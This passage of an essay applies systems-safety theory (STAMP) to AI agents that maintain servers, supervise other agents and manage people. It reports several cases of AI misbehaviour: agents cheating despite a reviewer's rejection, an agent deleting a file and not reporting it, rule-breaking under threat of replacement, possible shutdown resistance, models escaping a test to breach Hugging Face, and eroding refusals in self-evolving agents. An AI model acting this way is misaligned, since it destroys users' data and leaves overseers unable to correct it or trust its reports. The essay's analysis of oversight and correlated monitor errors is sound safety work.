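*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest catalogue of failures in teams of AI agents. Six human experts helped develop a list of 14 failure types, which a language model then used to label 1,642 records of runs from seven systems. The systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

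About 44% of the failures concerned the system's design, such as the roles and tasks given to each agent. About 32% were "inter-agent misalignment", which here means problems in the exchanges between agents, not unwanted goals. The remaining 24% or so were failures to check the result. Only inter-agent misalignment clearly requires more than one agent, because a single agent can also receive a poor task description or skip a check.

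These systems used models such as GPT-4o, so the failure rates are a poor guide to agents at the end of 2026. The study also measured reliability, counting unfinished or incorrect work, whereas the dangerous pairs in the table above could occur while both agents met their targets. Even so, two fixes that Cemri and colleagues tried raised success by only 9.4% and 15.6%, which suggests that small adjustments will not remove most coordination failures.

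*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines how agents influence one another by comparing ways of organising teams that estimate probabilities for prediction markets. In one case, agents that criticised each other's answers abandoned a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A third team, which had to reach a consensus, drifted towards the midpoint of its members' estimates. Each is a single case, so they illustrate possible failures but don't show how common they are.

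*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) can't establish that frequency either, because it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and the same habits may be common in discussions that reached the right one. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that errors can pass from agent to agent unchecked. The server company should therefore test both agents together on a copy of its servers, even if each has passed its own tests.

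### Copies and strangers

If both agents run on the same model, they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose each overlooks a bad backup with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both overlook it is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two agents each err 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors raises the chance that both err together from 0.25% to about 0.7%. A second agent can therefore add much less protection than expected, even if the two don't always err together. Agreement between copies of an agent is also weak evidence that they are right.

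Agents that reason alike can also have trouble dividing up work. If each concludes that the other will replace a missing backup, neither does it. If both decide to delete the largest idle volume, they may choose the same one and interfere with each other. People have this trouble too, but their different habits may lead them to different choices. An advantage of using copies of the same agent is that they are more likely to interpret a word such as "backup" the same way.

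Agents with different owners may not share a model or a manager. Kopeikin and colleagues distinguish controllers that engineers designed together from controllers that "meet in field". Leveson and Thomas give an example of the latter from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The cars moved with their engines off on a ferry, so the devices disabled them all, as their designers intended, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

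Something similar could happen if the server company rents space from a hosting provider whose agent deletes any volume that nobody has read for 60 days, since a good backup may go unread for years. The maintenance agent can't give the provider's agent orders, and the two have no common manager to notice the conflict. In aviation, air traffic control has authority over the airlines, which would otherwise all try to land at the most popular hour. No such authority oversees both the server company and its provider, so the server company needs a contract that requires notice before any deletion and lets it object.

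### Remedies and how they fail

**One authority for each process.** The company could let only the maintenance agent delete or move data, while the cost agent makes proposals. Leveson recommends this kind of clear assignment for emergencies, because if any employee may order an evacuation, each may wait for someone else to do it. She also wants a backup procedure in case the responsible person doesn't act. (An agent that directed both of the others would be another controller for the company to analyse.)

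A division of authority can break down over time, however. Before the Black Hawk shootdown, one controller on a radar aircraft was responsible for aircraft inside the no-fly zone and another for aircraft outside it. Nobody audited this division as it broke down, and on the day of the shootdown neither controller was controlling the helicopters. Software permissions hold up better than a written division of duties, because a cost agent without permission to delete can't gradually take over deletion.

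When one agent hands a storage volume over to another, a lost message can leave neither agent in charge if the first gives up its authority before the second confirms, or both in charge if the first waits for confirmation. The company should choose the less harmful error for each duty. The first agent should keep making backups until the second confirms, because duplicate backups only waste some space. But it should lose permission to delete before the handover begins, because two agents that both delete can destroy the records.

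A shared register of copies would give the agents the same information, but a false entry would then mislead both of them. Checking the register and acting on it must also be a single step, or both agents could read "two copies" and each delete one, leaving none. An agent could reserve a volume before changing it, but if the agent then crashed, the reservation would block everyone else, including an agent that needed to make an urgent backup. A time limit on reservations would fix that, but an agent that resumed work after its reservation expired might act as if it still held the volume.

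Without a priority rule, the maintenance agent might make a second copy every hour and the cost agent might delete it as a duplicate. The company could rule that a request to keep data overrides a request to delete it. But if the agents keep everything, a disk may fill up and stop a service, so the company has to write an exception in advance. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, similarly gives TCAS advice precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. An agent also has to know when it has been overruled, or it may repeat its request, as the air traffic controller in Zurich did.

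The storage service's rule against erasing a last copy also prevents the first combination in the table, as long as the service handles deletions one at a time and recounts the copies before each. Two more rules would prevent the next two combinations: refuse any move that puts every copy on one disk, and keep the latest backup until a newer one exists. To prevent the last combination, the company has to decide which agent makes a new copy when a disk fails, and which takes over if that agent doesn't.

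## What changes when an AI system supervises or manages?

The server company could settle disputes between its maintenance agent and its cost agent by putting a third agent over both. The third agent would hand out tasks, approve or reject requests and withdraw permissions, much as the engineer does now, but it would never operate on a disk directly. In STAMP it is still a controller, but the process it controls consists of other controllers.

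### What a controller needs higher up

Leveson's refinery manager and chief executive need a broader and coarser process model than an operator. The manager has to know how closely staff follow the safety requirements, but not whether a particular valve is open. Unlike a chief executive, a supervising agent could read every line of the server logs. It would still need facts that no single line contains, such as whether refused deletions are becoming more common or how often a trial restore from backup fails.

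Feedback also tends to arrive later at higher levels, and the quickest feedback may not be the best. In a public water supply, workers can quickly measure leftover chlorine as a sign of contamination, but laboratory analysis is more accurate and takes longer. The supervising agent would learn at once how much space a clean-up had freed, but it might not learn that a deleted record mattered until a customer asked for it months later.

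Organisations often deal with such delays by delegating decisions to people who get the information sooner. Leveson warns that the higher level must then state explicitly what it values, communicate this to the people below and measure the results. The official reports on the loss of the Mars Polar Lander and two other spacecraft all criticised how managers had moved from close oversight to more distant supervision.

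A higher controller acts mainly through rules, budgets and permissions, so it needs authority over them. An agent that can only comment on another agent's work has little control over that agent. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

The unsafe control actions depend on what the AI supervises.

| Role of the AI | Its commands | Unsafe control actions to look for |
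|---|---|---|
| Reviews other agents | Approve, reject, raise an alarm | Approves a script that erases the only copy; leaves an approval in force after the script has changed |
| Assigns work to other agents | Assign, set targets, grant permissions, cancel | Assigns a clean-up without passing on the rule about only copies; cancels a data transfer halfway |
| Directs people | Order, schedule, hire, recommend dismissal | Orders work that is dangerous on site; gives no order when staff may not act without one |

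### Reviewing other agents

A reviewer can approve bad work or reject good work. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found both errors when they used some models' answers to multiple-choice questions to mark the answers of others. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated more accurate models because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong.

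The second error matters if the server company has a small model review a stronger one to save money. The reviewer might reject a necessary repair that it doesn't understand. A reviewer that can run tests or read the backup program's records is less likely to make either error, because it doesn't have to rely on its prior assumptions.

Adding a reviewer can also make everyone else less careful. Leveson describes the loss of a Milstar satellite after someone made a typing error in the data the rocket's computer used to steer. Each testing group thought another had tested the software with the actual data, but nobody had. Similarly, a maintenance agent might skip a trial restore because a review comes next, while the reviewer assumes the agent has done one. The company should assign the trial to one of them and block approval until the result is attached to the request.

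### Assigning work to other agents

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an AI manager in a real but very small business. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop in Anthropic's office lunchroom. Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report to Cash and get its approval for financial decisions.

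Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. However, Cash, the manager, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop all the revenue involved. Cash had restricted one way of losing money while making greater use of others. A supervising agent at the server company could make the same mistake by counting deletions and ignoring overwritten files.

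The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of Cash. So much changed at once that nobody can isolate Cash's effect, and customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic also had more success with a third agent, which took over custom merchandise and left Claudius to sell food and drinks.

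Claudius also became confused about who was in charge. During a vote on a name for the new manager, a staff member persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to restore Cash to the post. An agent that takes orders from a supervisor therefore needs a way to identify the supervisor that doesn't rely on claims made in conversation, such as a credential that only the supervisor holds.

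### Directing people

Andon Labs has since opened businesses where AI managers direct human staff. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that delegates procurement, customer communications and logistics to other agents. When the lab's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

In STAMP, the staff of such a business are partly actuators, which carry out a controller's commands. Leveson calls the pilot the "primary TCAS actuator" because the collision-avoidance software can advise a climb but only the pilot can fly it. She adds that the pilot may not respond. Unlike a motor, a person may have a good reason for not responding.

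Mona, the AI manager of a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona then suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona's process model was wrong, and the people who were supposed to carry out its commands corrected it.

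This protection depends on people feeling free to object, which is harder when the manager can dismiss them. At Andon Market, the lab's shop in San Francisco, the lab employs the staff and guarantees their pay. It says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This arrangement probably makes the workers more willing to report a bad order.

The shop's manager is an agent called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It warned the employee and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. It then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out.

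The AI manager failed to give a command that its own policy required, which an analyst looking for a harsh AI boss would have missed. Lateness in a shop matters little, but at the server company the same failure could let a technician skip backup checks for months.

Luna's absence also caused trouble. When two doctors visited the shop in June, Luna was offline. The employee on duty could easily have completed the sale, but had no authority to take payment by any method without the manager. The doctors spent about two weeks trying to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken. A company with an AI manager has to decide in advance what staff may do when the AI is unavailable.

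How much Luna decides alone is unclear. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, says that Luna approved orders and changes to employees' schedules without asking anyone. The Next Web writes that every consequential decision has followed a human prompt. Both accounts could be true if schedule changes count as minor, although a scheduling mistake could leave nobody there to open the shop.

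Orders to people can also go out of date. During a test of a B-1A bomber, an engineer in the cockpit commanded the weapons bay door to close while a mechanic had it physically blocked. Leveson reports that the command remained active for several hours. When the block came off, the door closed and killed a worker. An AI manager's email could cause a similar accident if a technician reads it after conditions have changed. "Remove disk 4 before noon if its activity light is off" is a better order than "Remove disk 4" because it gives the technician a deadline and something to check.

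### Does a supervisor built on the same model add an independent check?

Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots, and attributed this to their sharing the same underlying model. In one case, an engineer asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead, so the second step in their approval process added nothing. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts.

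Using a different model for the supervisor should help with favouritism. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as judges of written answers from a range of other models. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

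Changing the model does less to remove shared mistakes. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Suppose a reviewer would fail 30% of the questions that a worker gets wrong. It would approve 18% of the worker's wrong answers, compared with 10% if it chose its own wrong answers at random.

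Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by only about two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on another, so most of the similarity remains between models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors. The models in both studies are now old, but that trend gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. At that correlation, a worker and a supervisor that each overlook a bad backup 5% of the time would both overlook it about 3.9% of the time, so the supervisor would catch few of the worker's mistakes. The correlation is probably lower for backups, because a surprising event makes all reasonable forecasters wrong in the same direction, whereas a reviewer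 can find a bad backup by checking it.

It is better to give the supervisor a narrower task and different information. Anthropic's replays of its security incidents support this. During one incident, Claude Mythos 5 missed signs that a system was real. Separate copies that saw its outputs one at a time usually noticed those signs, because they had a simpler question to answer and had not spent hours on the task. The server company's reviewer should likewise see the proposed command and the backup records before it reads the worker's argument for deletion.

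Giving the reviewer different information from the worker won't help if the two agents share an unwanted goal. A reviewer that gives the records as little weight as the worker does could read an accurate backup report and still approve the deletion. The filter on deletions is a better safeguard here because it doesn't use a language model.

Researchers who study AI reviewers run into the same problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on 90 plausible but faulty software patches. For one of the paper's questions, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified the reviews, and Opus 5.5 settled their disagreements. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models tested, and the paper states that no person checked these classifications.

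### Can a person at the top keep pace?

A human supervisor may be too slow to stop AI agents that work much faster. Barrett and colleagues point out that if feedback arrives too quickly for a person to react, the person has to predict what the system will do, and may predict it badly. If agents issue r commands a minute and d minutes pass between the first bad command and the engineer's order to stop, they will issue

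r × d

commands in the meantime. At 30 commands a minute and a delay of 20 minutes, that is 600 commands. At night the delay may be hours. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Cash had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Leveson doubts that people make good monitors even at a manageable speed. They lose concentration when they have nothing to do, and a reliable system gives them little practice at taking over. They may also depend on the automation for the information they need to tell whether it is wrong. An AI supervisor between the engineer and the working agents could make this worse by leaving a report she needs to see out of its summary.

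Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA can handle a weaker intelligence in charge of a stronger one, comparing this to an executive who controls an organisation that knows and does more than any one person could follow. They concede that AI systems may differ from people in speed, how hard they pursue an objective and how widely they can deceive. The comparison also leaves out how much an executive relies on employees who work at human speed and may refuse an improper order. Copies of one agent might all carry out such an order before anyone noticed.

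The executive sets limits instead of approving each transaction. The engineer can do the same by limiting how often the commands that matter most can run. If the engineer needs 20 minutes to respond and the company will accept at most one irreversible deletion in that time, the storage service should allow no more than three an hour. Restarts and other reversible commands can run more often. The seven-day holding area would allow a higher limit on deletions, since it would give her a week to notice a mistake.

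Such limits cover only the harms someone thought to limit. They also need a rule for when the engineer is asleep or busy. A deletion can wait for her answer, but a new backup after a disk failure can't, so the supervising agent should have standing permission to order the backup.

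## Who answers for the safety duties given to an AI system?

Leveson requires every safety responsibility to come with authority, accountability, and the controls and feedback needed to carry it out. Suppose a disk fails at night and the supervising agent, which has permission to order a new backup, doesn't order one. A second disk fails before morning and the records are lost. The company gave the agent the duty and the means to carry it out, but can't hold the agent accountable for neglecting that duty.

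### Duty, power and answering for the result

Responsibility here means a duty to make sure that something happens or doesn't. Authority is the power to give the commands that the duty requires. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question and judge it, and may face consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone for a loss, usually with money.

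| | Example at the server company | Can the agent hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Keep a backup of every record | Yes, its instructions can assign the duty |
| Authority | Order a backup without asking | Yes, the engineer can grant the permission |
| Accountability | Explain a lost record to the operations manager and face the consequences | No, it can write an explanation but has no job or licence to lose |
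| Liability | Compensate the customers | No, it owns nothing and customers cannot sue it |

The company can't fill the gap by making everyone responsible for safety. Leveson reports that the American intercontinental missile programme tried this in the 1950s because safety seemed too important to assign to one group. Many incidents followed, particularly where subsystems met, and the people running it learned that somebody had to lead the safety work.

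### The missing deterrent

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that safety is weaker when the decision-maker has nothing at stake. In his example, an agent has to rescue a failing physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, but that would hide the fault the scientists need to see. A human scientist would know before acting that this shortcut could damage her career. If an agent takes it, engineers can retrain the agent or restrict its tools, but the agent had nothing at stake when it chose.

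The arithmetic of the deletion shows what the deterrent adds. Let k be what a controller personally loses if someone discovers that it destroyed the only copy, and f the chance of discovery. It deletes the volume when

s > q × (w + f × k)

Suppose a technician, like the indifferent agent, values the records at only $100 and can save $200 by deleting the volume. Without a penalty, he always deletes it. Now suppose that if he destroys the only copy, he has a 50% chance of being found out and losing a job worth $50,000 to him. He then deletes the volume only if he thinks the chance that it is the only copy is below about 1 in 125. That threshold is still far above the company's limit of 1 in 5,000, but it is a large improvement for someone who doesn't care about the records. The indifferent agent still always deletes the volume, because its k is zero.

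### Does punishment make people safer?

Accountability is also supposed to make controllers report trouble, but the same penalty can work against safety by discouraging reports. Once the technician has destroyed the records, confessing costs him $50,000, while keeping quiet costs him $25,000 on average.

Leveson gives the example of a Japanese train driver who, in 2005, was on the phone trying to make sure that nobody would report him for a minor infraction. He failed to slow down for a curve, and the derailment killed him and 106 passengers. In a survey before the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, one worker wrote that he was petrified of dropping things because he might be fired, not because he might hurt someone. Many workers there entered false data in the safety reporting system.

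STAMP is meant to explain accidents, and Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety". But she still wants people held accountable, including managers who create pressure and developers who design error-prone systems. She would reserve punishment for gross negligence and disregard for other people's safety. For honest mistakes, she cites safety researcher Sidney Dekker's proposal to define accountability as responsibility for fixing the design problems behind them.

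The agent can't be accountable in this milder sense either. It may suggest a repair, but someone else has to decide whether to make it, pay for it and check that it worked. Having no job to lose also doesn't make an agent candid. The agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file finished its task without reporting the deletion.

### Could an AI system have something to lose?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that penalties can deter an AI system, because a competent agent with goals will avoid an action if the penalty would set those goals back, whether or not it has feelings. They also think that penalising only the humans behind an agent is not enough. If a shop employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee, because the employer usually could not have known of the plan or watched the employee's every move.

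One proposal is a company that humans own and AI systems run. The company would hold money and computing power in its own name, and a court could take these away. The AI systems would then have a reason to obey the law, since they would need those resources to pursue whatever goals they have.

This might work for an agent with stable, long-term goals. The server agent may have no goal that lasts beyond the current task, in which case a fine next month would not influence tonight's deletion. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that a penalised agent could copy itself and return with new credentials, as some people dodge debts by closing one company and opening another. It suggests that agents carry registered capital or insurance, which would at least compensate the victims.

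DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. In PropensityBench, agents that faced replacement broke rules more often, so the server company has little reason to try deterring agents with threats.

### Autopilots were never accountable

DeBardeleben holds that people and organisations should answer for AI systems, as they do for other machines. He therefore accepts part of the objection that conventional software has nothing to lose either, and that airlines have trusted autopilots for decades. His concern is what stops a bad action before anyone has to answer for it.

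The agent differs from the filter because it has discretion. When the filter refuses a deletion because the backup report is missing, it applies a rule that a programmer chose in advance, and a reviewer can read that rule and ask the programmer to defend it. Nobody decided in advance how the agent should weigh keeping an idle volume against meeting a storage target. Companies let people make such judgements partly because those people will have to answer for them, and a company loses that safeguard when it gives the judgement to an agent.

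The loss matters little for an agent that only summarises logs but a great deal for one that can erase data, where the company needs a substitute. DeBardeleben's substitute is a rule that the process proposing an action should never be its only approver and auditor.

### A gap in responsibility

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody who justly deserves the blame for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither could predict.

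Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift changed its own settings in response to the building's traffic. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

His conclusion is too strong for the server agent. The engineer could not have predicted which volume the agent would delete or when, but she knew it could delete volumes and might choose badly. She controlled its permissions, and the operations manager controlled whether the company used it at all. Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers. Foreseeing the kind of harm is often enough to make someone responsible for guarding against it. A real gap remains if nobody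 could reasonably have foreseen even the kind of harm, and society may then have to share the cost, for example through insurance.

A more practical problem arises when nobody knows who is running an agent. Nguyen and colleagues examined a case in which an agent on OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents, publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could find its operator. Arbel and colleagues would require a link from every AI action to a human. At the server company, this means giving each agent its own account with a named owner, so that the deletion of the volume can be traced to a person instead of just to "admin".

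### The nearest human takes the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Less than two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room didn't directly show the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had also directed workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish sees the same risk of being blamed for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona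 in 2018. The driver faced possible criminal charges, although other people had designed the car and its tests.

The engineer at the server company could end up in this position if she approves deletions based on a one-line summary. Her name would be on the approval, while the people who chose the summary, her workload and the model would not be visible.

An AI agent can also draw blame away from the people who decided what it could access and whether anyone would supervise it. In October 2026, Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* described an agent that had reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had access to the production server and nobody was supervising it.

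DeBardeleben objects in the same way to the claim that OpenAI's models "went rogue" in July 2026. The models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed their roughly 17,600 individual actions, but OpenAI had told them to pursue advanced attacks, made them less likely to refuse and relied on containment that failed.

### What the law requires

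The European Union's AI Act imposes oversight duties before any harm occurs. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. The listed uses include employment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An AI manager that recommends dismissals could therefore fall under the Act, while an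 agent that maintains an ordinary company's servers may not.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. That assumption failed badly at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers civil lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. Defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make them automatically liable, and they can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. If customers sued the server company in California, it couldn't simply blame the agent, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion or that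 the model's developer was partly at fault.

A similar excuse had already failed in a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before the Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. This was a small claim about information on a website, so it offers limited guidance on agents that delete data or sign contracts.

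Under both the Californian law and the Canadian decision, a company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software, but neither identifies which person in the company should have prevented the harm.

### Assigning a person to each duty

The server company therefore needs a named person for every duty it gives an agent, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Some published safety frameworks leave control actions without a named owner. The named person needs the authority to intervene, information that doesn't come only from the agent, and enough time.

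| Duty given to the agent | Person who answers for it | What the person can do | Independent information | What provides the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up every record | Engineer on call | Order a backup directly | Alerts from the backup program | A third copy, so that two disk failures do not destroy a record |
| Delete unused volumes | Engineer | Restore a volume; revoke permission to delete | The storage service's list of removed volumes | The seven-day holding area |
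| Restart failed services | Technician on call | Block further restarts | An alarm after three failed attempts | A standby server |
| Supervise the other agents | Operations manager | Suspend any agent | Audit results and trial restores | Limits on irreversible commands |

There is enough time only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is permanent

If the engineer needs five minutes to see an alert, 20 to investigate and five to respond, she can prevent only harms that take more than half an hour to become permanent. She would be too late to prevent an immediate deletion but would have ample time to stop one that goes through the holding area.

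*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds expertise and willingness to the requirements for effective oversight. An engineer with the power to stop the agent may still hesitate if each delay counts against her. The operations manager should tell her in advance that he will support her if she stops it and turns out to be wrong.

Under the definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), someone who approves everything without judging it is not an overseer. A company can tell from the workload, before anything goes wrong, that someone is an overseer in name only. Checking a hundred deletions a day at five minutes each would take the engineer more than eight hours, so she can't really be checking them. The company can also add harmless test requests with missing backups to her queue. If she approves them, the cause may be haste, poor information or lack of training, and the manager has to find out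 which.

If a reviewer misses a real problem because she had a hundred items to approve, whoever assigned them should answer for the workload. A company should not give an AI agent a safety duty unless someone has the time and information to oversee it.

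## How does safe control erode as an AI system and its surroundings change?

A company can give every safety duty to someone with the authority, information and time to carry it out, and the arrangement may still have stopped working a year later. According to *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004), systems reach a high-risk state without anyone deciding to take the risk, as people make a series of small adjustments until almost any slight error can lead to a major loss. An AI agent is another source of change, because its developer can retrain it and it may also learn while in use.

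### Rasmussen's boundary

This idea owes much to Jens Rasmussen. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The company goes out of business beyond the first, the staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and an accident can happen beyond the third. Written instructions never settle every detail of a job, so workers constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers encourage the variations that save money and workers keep the ones that save effort, so the work drifts towards the third boundary.

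Workers usually can't see that boundary. A hazardous plant has several defences, so skipping one has no visible effect, and the danger depends on whether people in other departments are skipping theirs. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Managers had put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port that required a different docking procedure. Others had allowed excess passengers and overloaded trucks, and a shipyard had added equipment that made the ship less stable. None of these people could see from their own jobs how all these decisions combined.

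Rasmussen concludes that preventing the final mistake would probably only have postponed such an accident, because another mistake would have triggered it. This is hard to test because he reasons from disasters, and there are no court reports on companies that drifted without having one. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, so the pressures he describes are enough to cause it. The simulation can't show that they did so in any particular company.

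The server company's filter on deletions could hide this kind of drift. Suppose the agent makes 100 deletion requests a day, and the filter wrongly allows one in 1,000 of the requests to delete an only copy. If one deletion request in 5,000 is for an only copy, the company can expect to lose records about once in 137 years. If the agent becomes a hundred times worse, so that one request in 50 is for an only copy, the company can expect a loss about once in 500 days. Staff could work with this far more dangerous agent for over a year and see no harm. But the filter's refusals would have risen from one every 50 days to two a day, and anyone who counted them would notice within a week.

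### When one part changes and the others do not

STAMP treats adaptation as a normal property of any system that includes people, so the control structure must keep enforcing safety constraints as everything around it changes. Leveson also borrows Leplat's idea of asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes but the parts that depend on it stay the same. This can happen without any pressure to reduce cost or effort if nobody traces the effects of a change.

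The European rocket Ariane 5 flew a different path from its predecessor, Ariane 4, but used the same software in its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's motion. The new path violated an assumption in that software, and the system sent an error message. The steering computer read the message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke up shortly after launch in 1996. The software had not deteriorated, and its assumption still held for Ariane 4.

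In the same way, people can end up working from different assumptions. Before the Black Hawk shootdown, the controllers on the radar aircraft stopped using code names for the helicopters' destinations. The helicopter pilots kept reporting their destinations in code because they assumed the controllers still used it.

### Four changes in an AI controller

Leveson, following Thomas, contrasts automated controllers, whose control algorithms stay basically fixed between updates, with people, who revise theirs as they get feedback and as their goals change. A learning agent is software, but it changes as people do. An agent that doesn't learn can still become unsafe if its developer replaces the model or the servers stop resembling anything in its training data.

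| Change | Process model that goes stale | Feedback that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Training updates the agent's weights, the numbers that determine its responses | The engineer's model of the agent | Results on the same test tasks before and after the update |
| The agent's stored memory grows | The engineer's model of the agent, and the agent's model of the servers if it relies on old notes | Results on the same tasks with and without the memory; a comparison of old notes with the servers |
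| The developer replaces the model | The engineer's model of the agent | The old and new models' answers to the same recorded requests |
| The world moves away from the training data | The agent's model of the servers | Differences between what the agent predicts and what the servers report |

These changes can also combine. Two models might each be safe with their own notes, but if the new model inherits the old one's notes, it may take "backup checked" to mean that someone restored the files, when the old model used the phrase only to record that the report looked normal.

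Changes in the agent's surroundings are the hardest to detect by testing. Suppose the backup program is updated so that "complete" means a job has been queued, but the agent still takes it to mean that the backup exists. Tests on a replica of the servers will miss this if the replica runs the old program, so the company also needs feedback from the live system, such as a trial restore.

### Agents that change themselves

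Three studies have tested agents that learn after deployment. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that retrain themselves, store experience, write their own tools or rearrange the steps of their work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied only stored experience, keeping every model's weights fixed. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) penalized agents for using a tool and measured whether they stopped using it.

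| Study | What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Memory, over three rounds of coding tasks | Requests for malicious code that the agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
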